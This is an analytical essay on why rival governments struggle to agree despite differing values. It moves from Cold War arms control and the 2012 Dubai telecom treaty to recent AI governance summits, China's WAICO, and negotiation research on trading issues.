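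In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Scholars have disagreed ever since about why the Soviet Union accepted these limits.

Adler credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control, and their government adopted it as the basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and took legal form in the ABM Treaty. Adler also cites the strategist Johan Holst's observation that Western participants often expected to convince their Eastern counterparts by logical argument. On Adler's account, they were perhaps right that a rival could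 come to share their reasoning, but it took years of contact between experts, longer than they expected.

Benjamin Lambeth, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argued in *Soviet Strategic Conduct and the Prospects for Stability* (1980) that Soviet leaders signed purely out of self-interest, to head off American technology that threatened to make their own missiles less effective. He found no evidence that they thought deterrence ought to be mutual. In his account, they accepted their vulnerability because they could not yet avoid it, and they spent heavily to change that.

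The reversal between 1967 and 1970 supports Lambeth's account. A deep-rooted Soviet belief in defence is unlikely to have given way in three years, but the balance of forces had shifted, and each country's negotiating position shifted with it. Adler's account is still hard to rule out, because leaders need some theory to work out where their interests lie. A Soviet general who thought only that defences saved lives would have had no reason to trade his country's away. If he had absorbed the American argument, he could see that his country might be better off with weak defences on both sides than with strong ones, even if he disliked mutual vulnerability.

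Dodge, who writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours missile defence, thinks mirror-imaging produced bad treaties. She quotes a description of the American approach to SALT as "a seminar" in which "we would educate the Soviets". She thinks the Soviets instead learned that they could benefit from American eagerness for agreements. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited.

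The radar, which Soviet leaders eventually admitted was a violation, is good evidence against the assumption that the Soviet Union would keep its word. The growth in warheads is weaker evidence. The 1972 agreements limited launchers and interceptors but not warheads, and the United States had begun fitting several warheads to each missile before the Soviet Union did. American negotiators left warheads unlimited partly because they wanted the United States to be free to add them. This flaw in the agreements came from an American interest and can be explained without any mistaken belief about Soviet values. Nobody knows, also, how many warheads either country would have built without a treaty.

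Dodge also points to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Arms controllers had warned that leaving would set off a new arms race, but Russia signed a treaty cutting deployed warheads only five months after the United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. By then the Cold War was over and Russia was short of money. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as an answer to the withdrawal. James Schlesinger, later an American defence secretary, had argued in the 1960s that rivals do respond to each other, but that budgets and military bureaucracies slow them down. His view fits this history better than either McNamara's quick spiral or Dodge's claim that America's adversaries arm with minimal regard for what it does. Dodge's claim is also hard to reconcile with her own argument that Ronald Reagan's programmes helped persuade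 Soviet leaders to reform.

The argument that mirror-imaging made the ABM Treaty worse is weak, but mirror-imaging did lead some Americans to expect too much of the treaty. They took the Soviet signature to mean that Moscow had accepted their idea of stability. When the Soviet Union kept building missiles, they felt cheated, even though the agreement had not forbidden most of those missiles. Their disappointment contributed to the decline of arms control in the late 1970s.

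### Assuming too much difference

The disappointment also led to a body of research. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, another RAND study, Snyder (1977) examined American plans for limited nuclear war, which relied on both sides showing restraint, for instance by sparing certain targets. Snyder argued that such restraint conflicted with deep-rooted Soviet beliefs about war, so Soviet leaders might not observe it. Mirror-imaging would have been far more dangerous here than in a negotiation, because the Americans could have discovered their mistake only after nuclear war had begun.

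Snyder qualified his argument by warning that the evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep-rooted beliefs could change, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as much as doctrine. Later writers on "the Russian mind" often left these warnings out.

Two years later, in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, the British scholar Ken Booth extended the criticism to strategists in general. He argued that they wrote about "rational" states as if rationality were the same in every country, and so treated their own society's priorities as good sense. He advised setting aside one's own assumptions long enough to see a problem as the other side sees it, which an analyst can do without agreeing with the other side about anything.

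Lambeth noted that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war as much as Americans did and gave deterrence the same importance, but the two sides differed over what it required. Americans relied on the threat of retaliation, while Soviet planners wanted forces that could fight and win if deterrence failed. He advised the United States to stop waiting for the Soviet Union to converge on Western concepts and to appeal to Soviet "sensitivities and insecurities" instead. In practice this meant building the new MX missile and perhaps ending the SALT process in its existing form. Lambeth thought he had understood the Soviet Union better, yet he recommended more weapons, which suggests that a better understanding of other cultures does not necessarily make agreements easier.

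An analyst can also overcorrect. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found an example in the study of China, which Chinese and Western writers had often described as reluctant to use force. In *Cultural Realism*, first published in 1995, Johnston (2020) compared the preferences expressed in ancient Chinese military texts with Ming dynasty policy towards the Mongols between 1368 and 1644. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China*, he concluded that China had two strategic cultures. One was idealised and served to justify decisions in acceptable language. Officials acted on the other, which held that conflict was normal, that the enemy's gain was China's loss and that force was effective.

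Many European statesmen would have recognised that outlook. Johnston therefore suggested that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than people who study them suppose. He still thought culture mattered, because he saw power politics as a set of learned ideas that societies with very different literatures had acquired.

His main case is one dynasty facing one enemy, so it cannot settle how China behaves today. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, agrees that China has not been uniquely peaceful and cites a Chinese military academy's count of 3,790 wars in the country's history. But Stevens finds a distinctive preference for striking a sudden, overwhelming blow and withdrawing once the enemy has learned a lesson. Stevens concedes that it is not feasible to prove that Chinese leaders under Xi Jinping draw on the classics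 when making decisions. The resemblance between an ancient text and a modern campaign could be a coincidence.

Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, calls the opposite of mirror-imaging "maximum difference imaging" and thinks the United States and China may be especially prone to it. Americans credit the Chinese with a special gift for deception and long-term planning, while Chinese writers describe Americans as bent on domination and themselves as inherently peaceful. Johnston recommends asking what particular decision-makers believe about how common conflict is, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, and whether force works. He identifies at least three sets of answers within China, including the liberal view that trade and international institutions will restrain conflict. A negotiator who asks these questions may find that her counterpart's answers are much like her own.

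### Dubai, 2012

Arms control involved two governments that feared the same catastrophe. Almost every government has a stake in the internet, and none faces destruction if negotiations about it fail. In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty, written when international telecommunications mostly meant telephone calls between national monopolies. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new text, 89 signed at the end of the conference and 55 did not.

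The United States and its allies defended what they called an open internet, on which people anywhere can reach the same information and express themselves freely. They wanted engineers, companies and civic groups to keep running the network alongside governments. In a 2010 speech, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, linked the open internet to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and described it as benefiting all of humanity.

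China and Russia led the other camp. In a policy paper published the same year, the Chinese government declared that the internet within its territory fell under Chinese sovereignty. Under cyber sovereignty, as Xi Jinping later developed the idea, each state may choose how to develop and regulate the internet without interference from others. This principle is also universal, since it gives every state the same right. But the right belongs to governments, and a Chinese blogger whose posts are removed has no say in how her government uses it.

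The proposed text was milder than either ideal. It excluded the content of communications and committed states to apply the rules in line with their human rights obligations. American officials objected to new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which they thought governments could use to justify inspecting and blocking speech. They also disliked a non-binding resolution that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance.

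Delegates split over a sentence recognising member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. African governments had proposed it, and countries under American sanctions, such as Sudan, had an interest in it because sanctions had cut their people off from some online services. The conference adopted it by 77 votes to 33, although the agency's head had promised to proceed by consensus. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign.

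Supporters of an open internet were voting against a right of access, which must have seemed strange in Khartoum. The Americans replied that the right was one for governments, whereas human rights belong to people. The two sides used "access" to mean different things, as people do with "fairness" in AI ethics. Even so, the United States understood that the sentence on access was aimed partly at its sanctions, and the sentence's supporters understood why the United States objected.

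The universality assumption explains part of the resistance to the American position. Many American officials regarded the existing arrangements as neutral because no government ran the internet. But ICANN, the Californian organisation that coordinates internet addresses and domain names, did a central part of that work under contract to the US Department of Commerce. Other governments saw a network that the United States supervised but described as belonging to everyone. The US Congress voted unanimously against any greater role for the United Nations, and this agreement at home made it easy to assume that only censors could disagree.

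The list of signatories shows that others did disagree. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, all democracies, signed alongside China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, while India, Japan, Kenya and the Philippines did not. A division between civilisations would not have put South Korea and Japan on opposite sides. The numbers are also a poor measure of support for censorship or freedom, since some delegations held back only to consult their capitals.

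Money and control explain much of the disagreement that values do not, and each side could have understood the other's values perfectly and still voted as it did. National telephone companies had lost income as people moved from international calls to internet services, and several governments hoped to make the largest internet companies, which were mostly American, pay more for the traffic they generated. The United States had reasons to protect those companies and its own influence. Governments that wanted to censor the internet had little need for a treaty to do so, because many were already censoring it.

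The failure also did less harm than speakers at the time suggested. States that had not accepted the new rules stayed under the 1988 rules, and data continued to cross borders. In June 2013 a group of experts from 15 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that state sovereignty applies to governments' conduct online and that efforts to secure networks must respect human rights. They did not say what either principle would require of a government that blocks a foreign website, which is probably why they could all accept both.

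If the assumption kept the open-internet camp from getting a better result in Dubai, it probably did so on the question of who supervised the network. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the United States monitored internet communications, and its claim to be a neutral guardian became much harder to defend. In 2014 Washington announced that it would give up its contract with ICANN, on condition that no other government or group of governments took its place, and it did so in 2016. This met one of its critics' oldest complaints without accepting cyber sovereignty. If the United States had made the offer before Dubai, Brazil and some of the other democracies might have been easier to win over. China and Russia probably would not have been, since they wanted governments to have more control over the internet, whoever held the contract.

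## Are values the real obstacle, or misunderstanding and rivalry?

Governments have held AI summits since 2023, and nearly everything they have signed there is voluntary. Some observers blame conflicting values. Others think governments misunderstand each other and would otherwise agree on more. Still others blame competition for power, markets and advanced chips.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

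| Main obstacle | Governments that should be furthest apart | Agreement should get easier when |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting values | Those whose societies differ most on the moral question at issue | Drafters leave that question out, or values change |
| Misunderstanding | Those that know each other least | Officials and researchers meet, translate and check |
| Rivalry | The strongest competitors, whatever their cultures | The balance of gains changes |

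The speed of a policy change is another clue to whether values or interests caused it. A society's values usually take decades to change, while a trade deal can change a government's interests in a month. But a sudden change doesn't prove that interests were the cause, because an election can also bring in leaders with different values.

A dispute can have more than one cause. For example, a company that profits from fear of a foreign rival has little reason to correct a mistranslation that makes the rival look dangerous.

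### The case for misunderstanding

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and four colleagues in Cambridge and Beijing argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between the cultures of Europe and North America and those of East Asia. According to Gabbott's 2023 essay *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, they thought a global agreement on regulating AI was achievable.

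ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues claim only that misunderstandings matter more than people suppose, which could be true even if rivalry matters more. The claim is hard to test because nobody has measured how much mistrust comes from each source. They relied on examples and a workshop with British, Chinese and Japanese scholars, and left power politics for others to study. They thought the misunderstanding was uneven because many Chinese researchers read English but few Western researchers read Chinese. Chinese participants at the workshop admitted that they also misperceived the West, by treating the United States as if it were the whole of it.

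ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues used privacy as one example, noting that Chinese regulators banned 100 apps in 2019 for breaking privacy rules, although many Westerners assume that Chinese companies may collect whatever data they like. Later events support their point about companies. China passed its personal information law in 2021, and a year later regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for its handling of data. The United States still had no general federal privacy law when Gabbott wrote. But the Chinese law gives state bodies wide room to use personal data in their official work, and Gabbott notes that China has used AI surveillance against minorities. Europeans who learn that China does regulate its companies may therefore still object to what the Chinese police do.

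Another example was China's social credit system, which Western journalists often described as a single score that the government gives every citizen. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed out that it was a collection of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and corrupt local officials, and that financial companies issued most of the scores. They were right, and the government did not later introduce the feared national score. But the system did include blacklists, and by mid-2019 the authorities had stopped people on them from buying more than 20 million plane tickets.

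Chinese people could misunderstand the social credit system too. The political scientists Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) found that Chinese students supported it less after learning that the government could use it for repression. In 2021 China and the other UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Chinese officials may have accepted the wording because they did not think it described anything in China, in which case the agreement rested on a misunderstanding.

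ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also examined how China's 2017 plan for AI was translated. Some translators rendered its goal for 2030 as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI". Chinese has no articles, and the former diplomat Fu Ying explained that China wanted to be "a" centre, not the only one. Her reading is plausible, and this better translation removes the suggestion that China wanted to exclude everyone else. But the goal is still ambitious, because the same sentence of the plan also calls for China's AI to reach a world-leading level overall.

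Their last example, the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, is the weakest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited the principles' call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights as evidence that Chinese and Western guidelines overlap. The overlap is real, but as they themselves warned, shared keywords can have different meanings. One of the five authors, Zeng Yi, also worked at the academy that issued the principles, so he was well placed to know what the drafters meant but was not a neutral witness.

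By 2023 ÓhÉigeartaigh was putting more weight on interests. He told Gabbott that if there was a race, it was between American technology companies, and that he worried they were using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. Gabbott cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the US Senate that some privacy rules for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. She also notes that Schmidt, who misread the 2017 plan, ran a venture capital firm whose companies had won large federal contracts.

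Governments can also find it useful to blame misunderstanding. In June 2023 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, attributed tensions to Washington's "wrong perception" of China and demanded that the United States stop suppressing Chinese technology. By then the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for eight months. American officials wanted to slow China's progress in military AI, and Chinese officials knew it, so clearer communication would not have ended the restrictions.

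### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The closing statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), calls for AI to be "human rights based" and mentions gender equality and linguistic diversity. Its 60 listed signatories include China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

If civilisations were the main dividing line, China should have refused and the United States should have signed. But this does not rule out values. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Some of these disagreements are moral, but they divide Americans at least as much as they divide America from China. Joe Biden's administration, which had left office three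 weeks earlier, would probably have found the same text easy to sign.

China's signature committed it to little, as did its endorsement of the G20's AI principles, so both are weak evidence of shared values. Signing also let China look more cooperative than the United States.

Britain's refusal to sign is harder to explain by values. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington and said the decision was about "our own national interest".

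A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States and Britain endorsed a declaration along with China, Russia and the EU. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers. The drafters opened with a Sanskrit motto that means "welfare for all, happiness of all". They used the word "voluntary" ten times, promised to respect national sovereignty, and left out human rights, gender and even the word "safety".

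The American change of position could reflect a dispute over values, since the drafters had removed the language that offended Washington. It could also reflect rivalry, since the United States gave up nothing in the declaration and its delegation had come to sell technology. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, had not softened his view of international rules. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* quotes his statement that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

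Britain's endorsement is more revealing, because the New Delhi text has even less on global governance than the Paris one, and little more on national security than a recognition that security in AI systems is important. If these gaps had been Britain's main reasons for refusing in 2025, it should have refused again. A wish to stay close to the United States explains both decisions better, although the British government may also have cared less about the wording once nobody else was objecting.

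The list of endorsers contains another hint of rivalry. It includes Bangladesh, Nepal, Bhutan, Sri Lanka and the Maldives, but not Pakistan, which shares much of its history and culture with India and has fought several wars with it. India may not have asked Pakistan to sign, or Pakistan may have declined. Either way, cultural distance is unlikely to be the reason.

### Europe and the United States

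Huntington placed Europe and North America in one civilisation, yet they regulate technology very differently. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the United States has no federal equivalent. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "three-way rift" over AI between Europe, the United States and China.

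Europeans and Americans do differ in their values. The legal historian James Whitman argued in 2004 that continental Europeans protect privacy mainly as a matter of dignity, so they worry about employers and newspapers as well as the state. He thought Americans protect it mainly as a form of liberty and worry most about the government. Vance made a similar argument about speech. He supported protecting children from online predators, but said that stopping adults from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation was a different matter.

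But values explain the general direction of European law better than its details. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. French and German values had not changed that autumn, but France now had a promising AI company, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. CSIS observed that by the Paris summit President Emmanuel Macron was describing a European model of AI that protected creativity, intellectual property and children, whereas European officials had usually spoken of fundamental rights and safety.

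Policy also varies within the United States. California passed a privacy law in 2018 that has much in common with Europe's, and in 2025 it required developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans. China's privacy law resembles the European one more closely than any American federal law does. These laws would have been hard to predict from a country's culture alone.

Financial interests probably widen the disagreement between the United States and Europe. The largest companies affected by European technology laws are American, and Vance complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on them. European officials can sincerely believe in data protection while also being aware that foreign companies pay most of the fines. Misunderstanding seems to play only a small part, since few governments know each other better.

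### Do cultural divides predict conflict?

Political scientists have tested Huntington's theory on a much larger sample than a few summits and laws. Bruce Russett, John Oneal and Michaelene Cox (2000) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 1992 and recorded when one state threatened or used military force against the other. They asked whether pairs from different civilisations clashed more often than other pairs with similar borders, alliances, relative power, political systems and trade.

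States that shared a civilisation were less likely to clash with each other only if both were Western. In other civilisations, they were as likely to fight each other as states from different civilisations were. Clashes between states from different civilisations also became less common as the Cold War faded. Civilisation was of limited help in predicting which states would ally.

Huntington replied that his theory was about the world after the Cold War, but nearly all the data came from before it ended. The objection is fair, though the trend in the last years of the data went against his theory. A more serious difficulty for AI governance is that countries can avoid war without agreeing on rules. Canada and the United States, for example, are very unlikely to fight but could easily fail to agree on a testing standard.

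Angelo Romano and colleagues (2021) studied cooperation more directly in an experiment with 18,411 people in 42 nations. The participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players decides whether to keep some money or give it to the other. In a simple version, each player starts with 10 coins and any gift doubles in value. Both players end with 20 coins if they both give everything, and with 10 if they both keep everything. But if only one gives everything, the giver ends with nothing and the other ends with 30. Each player therefore does better by keeping her coins, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both gave than if both kept.

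Participants gave more to players they knew were compatriots than to players they knew were foreign. This preference was about equally strong in all the nations, and it did not depend on how different the foreigner's culture was. It also appeared whether or not others could see the participants' decisions.

Romano and colleagues found that people gave less to foreigners than to compatriots, regardless of how distant the foreigners' culture was. If differences in values were the cause, people would have given least to foreigners from the most distant cultures. A French person and a Belgian may trust each other slightly less than they trust their compatriots even though they agree about nearly everything. The stakes were small and the players were anonymous, whereas diplomats have instructions and know their counterparts, so the result shows only that people can favour their own side without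 any clash of values. Governments that answer to such people will probably find it hard to share gains from AI with foreigners of any culture.

### "Asian values"

Governments nonetheless often cite culture to explain their own policies. In the early 1990s Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia argued that Asian societies put family, order and the community before individual freedom, and told Western governments to stop pressing them to adopt liberal democracy. In 1993 Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal but disputed how outsiders should apply them, declaring that people must bear in mind national and regional differences and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds.

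Amartya Sen replied in a 1997 lecture and again in his 1999 article on democracy. He showed how varied Asian traditions are and challenged Lee's argument that discipline brings growth. Singapore had grown fast under a strict government, but so had Botswana under a democratic one, and statistical studies found no clear advantage for authoritarian rule. Sen also argued that no major famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In China, tens of millions of people starved between 1958 and 1961 while the government kept its disastrous policies, with no newspaper or opposition party to challenge it.

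Sen also noticed that the argument came mainly from people in power, while dissidents in the same countries asked for the freedoms their rulers called foreign. One of them, the South Korean Kim Dae-jung, answered Lee in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994. He cited the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who taught that the people may overthrow a king who governs badly. Kim had survived a death sentence for his politics, and South Koreans elected him president in 1997.

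Sen and Kim refuted the claim that Asia has a single set of values hostile to democracy. They did not show that the average Singaporean weighs order against freedom the same way as the average Swede, and surveys have found some differences. Lee's claim may hold for many of his own voters but not for Asia as a whole. Many people lost interest in the argument after the financial crisis of 1997–98, when Asian growth no longer looked miraculous. The crisis was a poor reason to drop the argument, because it did not settle what people in Asia value.

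### China's Global Civilization Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global Civilization Initiative at a meeting of political parties in March 2023. He asked countries to respect the diversity of civilisations, to value their own history while renewing it, and to increase exchanges between their peoples. He also told them not to impose their own values or models on others. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal for an annual day of dialogue among civilisations.

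The initiative resembles the "Asian values" argument, but Xi also made a universal claim. He listed peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as "common values of humanity", and added that different civilisations understand them differently. A liberal could accept almost all of this. But as with cyber sovereignty, governments usually decide what their civilisation's understanding is, so a Uyghur or a Tibetan who understands freedom differently from Beijing gains nothing from a rule that outsiders must respect Chinese civilisation.

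Chinese institutions also claim to have found values that everyone already shares. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls "People-Centered and AI for Good" the fundamental value consensus for governing AI. Zeng Yi and ÓhÉigeartaigh led the programme that produced it, and the contributors included people from Chinese companies and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia.

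The World Internet Conference's report, written largely in Beijing, also makes the universality assumption. It expects this consensus because most governments depend for their legitimacy on protecting dignity, welfare and safety, and all of them face risks that cross borders. These reasons support a general wish to use AI well, but not the report's further claim that the risks create a natural agreement on matters such as algorithmic transparency and privacy. Governments disagree sharply, for example, about whether a citizen may keep secrets from the police.

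In its report, the World Internet Conference blames rivalry for the failure of cooperation. It criticises export controls, technological blockades and rules that "small cliques" make for themselves. China is the main target of the controls and is outside most of the cliques, so this explanation suits its government. The explanation is also largely accurate, since the restrictions exist and their supporters say they are meant to preserve a technological lead. The conference says much less about how China's own political system might make other governments reluctant to share technology with it.

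### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to advance its approach, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered principle", and promote cooperation on AI that is beneficial, safe and fair.

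MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China became the first to approve the agreement that month (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026); Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026)).

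A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. They found that several Western-led bodies admit members on the basis of shared values such as democracy, while WAICO's proposed design was open to any sovereign state. To compare priorities, they gave each body a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and combined five of them:

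orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0 and the African Union's AI strategy +1.5. The UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI scored 0, the Council of Europe's convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. The African Union's score suggests that China did not invent the demand to put development first.

The formula treats safety as the opposite of sovereignty and development, which is questionable. A body that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would score 3 − 1, or +2.0, the same as WAICO. The index therefore cannot identify a government that dislikes Western language about rights but worries about losing control of AI, a combination of views that Chinese officials have expressed. Guey and most of his co-authors also work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they coded WAICO from statements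 of intent, before it had done anything.

The organisation has no values test, but it still has values, including respect for sovereignty, and the purposes in the UN Charter include encouraging respect for human rights. Its members did not reject the Western approach by joining. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia had all signed the Paris statement, which refers to human rights. The founders come from at least five of Huntington's civilisations, so a common culture cannot have brought them together.

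A wish for technology and influence is a better explanation. The notes to CISS's Tsinghua podcast *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) mention 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Many of these countries had no part in writing the OECD or G7 principles. China gains too, since it hosts the headquarters and can present itself as the leader of a large group of states. A member may know this and still think the training is worth having.

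### American values and American exports

American officials have also mixed universal and national claims. In *Remarks*, his Paris speech, Vance (2025) promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and stay free from ideological bias, but he also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips. He invited other countries to follow the American approach to regulation "if it makes sense for your nations". He did not apply the same qualification to European rules on American companies.

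The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses similar language. It includes a section on ensuring that advanced AI protects "free speech and American values", and it requires the systems the government buys to be objective. It also criticises some international bodies for promoting cultural agendas that conflict with American values. American officials therefore present their values both as American and as a neutral standard that should suit everyone. The plan recommends exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

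In New Delhi, American officials adopted the word "sovereignty", which China has long favoured. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". For the Americans, a country becomes sovereign in AI partly by buying American technology and running it at home. A Chinese official would reply that a country which depends on American chips can lose them whenever American policy changes. China makes a comparable offer in universal terms. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good", although Chinese companies also hope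 to sell it.

### When a claim serves an interest

Each of these claims helps the government that makes it. "Asian values" protected ruling parties from foreign criticism, and the Global Civilization Initiative does the same for China's. American talk of openness and free speech helps American companies enter foreign markets. The claims may still be true. European rules on misinformation may suppress legitimate opinions, and Western governments may have tried to impose their values on others.

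To check such claims, listeners can look for witnesses with less to gain. Kim Dae-jung was a better witness than either Lee or an American diplomat on whether Koreans wanted democracy, because he had nearly been killed for saying they did. A European journalist with no stake in American technology companies would be a better witness than Vance on whether the Digital Services Act restricts speech. Brazil is a better witness than China on whether the West imposes its values through AI rules, because Brazil signed both the Paris statement and the WAICO agreement and has less to gain from discrediting either side.

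Governments can also back their claims by acting against their own interests. China could show that it takes a "people-centered" principle seriously by letting citizens use it in court against a state agency whose software had harmed them. The United States could show that it values other countries' sovereignty over AI by continuing to sell chips to a government that had just fined an American company.

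## How can parties agree without sharing values?

Governments that distrust each other's values still sign agreements, in two main ways. Each can give way on the issue it cares less about, or both can accept the same rule for different reasons. Neither method requires one government to change the other's values, but a negotiator who assumes that everyone shares her priorities or reasons may overlook both.

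### Trading one issue for another

Suppose two governments, A and B, disagree about two rules. A wants companies to report a wide range of AI incidents, while B wants them to report only a narrow range. A wants governments to be free to restrict trade in chips and software, while B wants strict limits on such restrictions. Getting its way on reporting is worth 8 points to A, and getting its way on trade is worth 2. For B, reporting is worth 2 points and trade is worth 8.

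They could meet halfway on both rules, or each could win on the rule it cares about more:

| Deal | Worth to A | Worth to B | What A expects B to get if it thinks B shares its priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| A wins on reporting, B on trade | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Both governments prefer the second deal. But if A assumes that B's priorities match its own, it expects B to get only 2 points and to refuse, so it never makes the offer.

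The benefit comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If a and b are the points out of 10 that A and B attach to reporting, then:

A's gain over meeting halfway = a − 5

B's gain over meeting halfway = 5 − b

Each government gains 3 points if the values are 8 and 2, but only 1 if they are 6 and 4. If both attach 8 points to reporting, A gains 3 and B loses 3, so B would be right to refuse. Assuming that the other side has the same values usually makes people too optimistic about agreement, but here it makes A too pessimistic, because A thinks both governments are competing for the same thing.

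A could ask B what it wants, but B has a reason to hide the answer. If B knows A's priorities, it can pretend to care about reporting and demand a quarter of what is at stake there, as well as everything on trade. A would get 6 points and B 8.5, and A might accept because 6 is better than 5.

A can learn more by offering two packages that it likes equally. The first, in which A wins on reporting and B wins on trade, is worth 8 points to A. The second, in which A wins on trade and gets three-quarters of what it wants on reporting, is also worth 8. If B shared A's priorities, it would be indifferent between them, since each would give it 2 points. In fact, the first gives B 8 points and the second gives it half a point. If B quickly chose the first, A could infer that their priorities differ.

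### What negotiators get wrong

In a typical negotiation experiment, two people play a buyer and a seller, and each has a private list of how many points each possible term is worth. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people began by expecting the other person's interests to be completely opposed to theirs. Many then discovered that both could gain, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), the same researchers studied what negotiators said while thinking aloud. After five minutes, the accurate negotiators already differed from the biased ones in six ways.

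Negotiators can also fail to notice that they want the same thing. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a reading for a business-school course, describes a simulation by Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues and had identical preferences on two of them. On at least one of those two issues, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Thompson and Hastie found that this error was unrelated to the error of assuming that interests are opposed on every issue. A negotiator who has learned that her counterpart's priorities differ from hers could therefore still haggle over an issue on which they already agree.

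Such failures are common in the laboratory. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which people settled for terms worse for both sides than others they could easily have had. Some did so even when they knew their interests were compatible, so better information would not have been enough.

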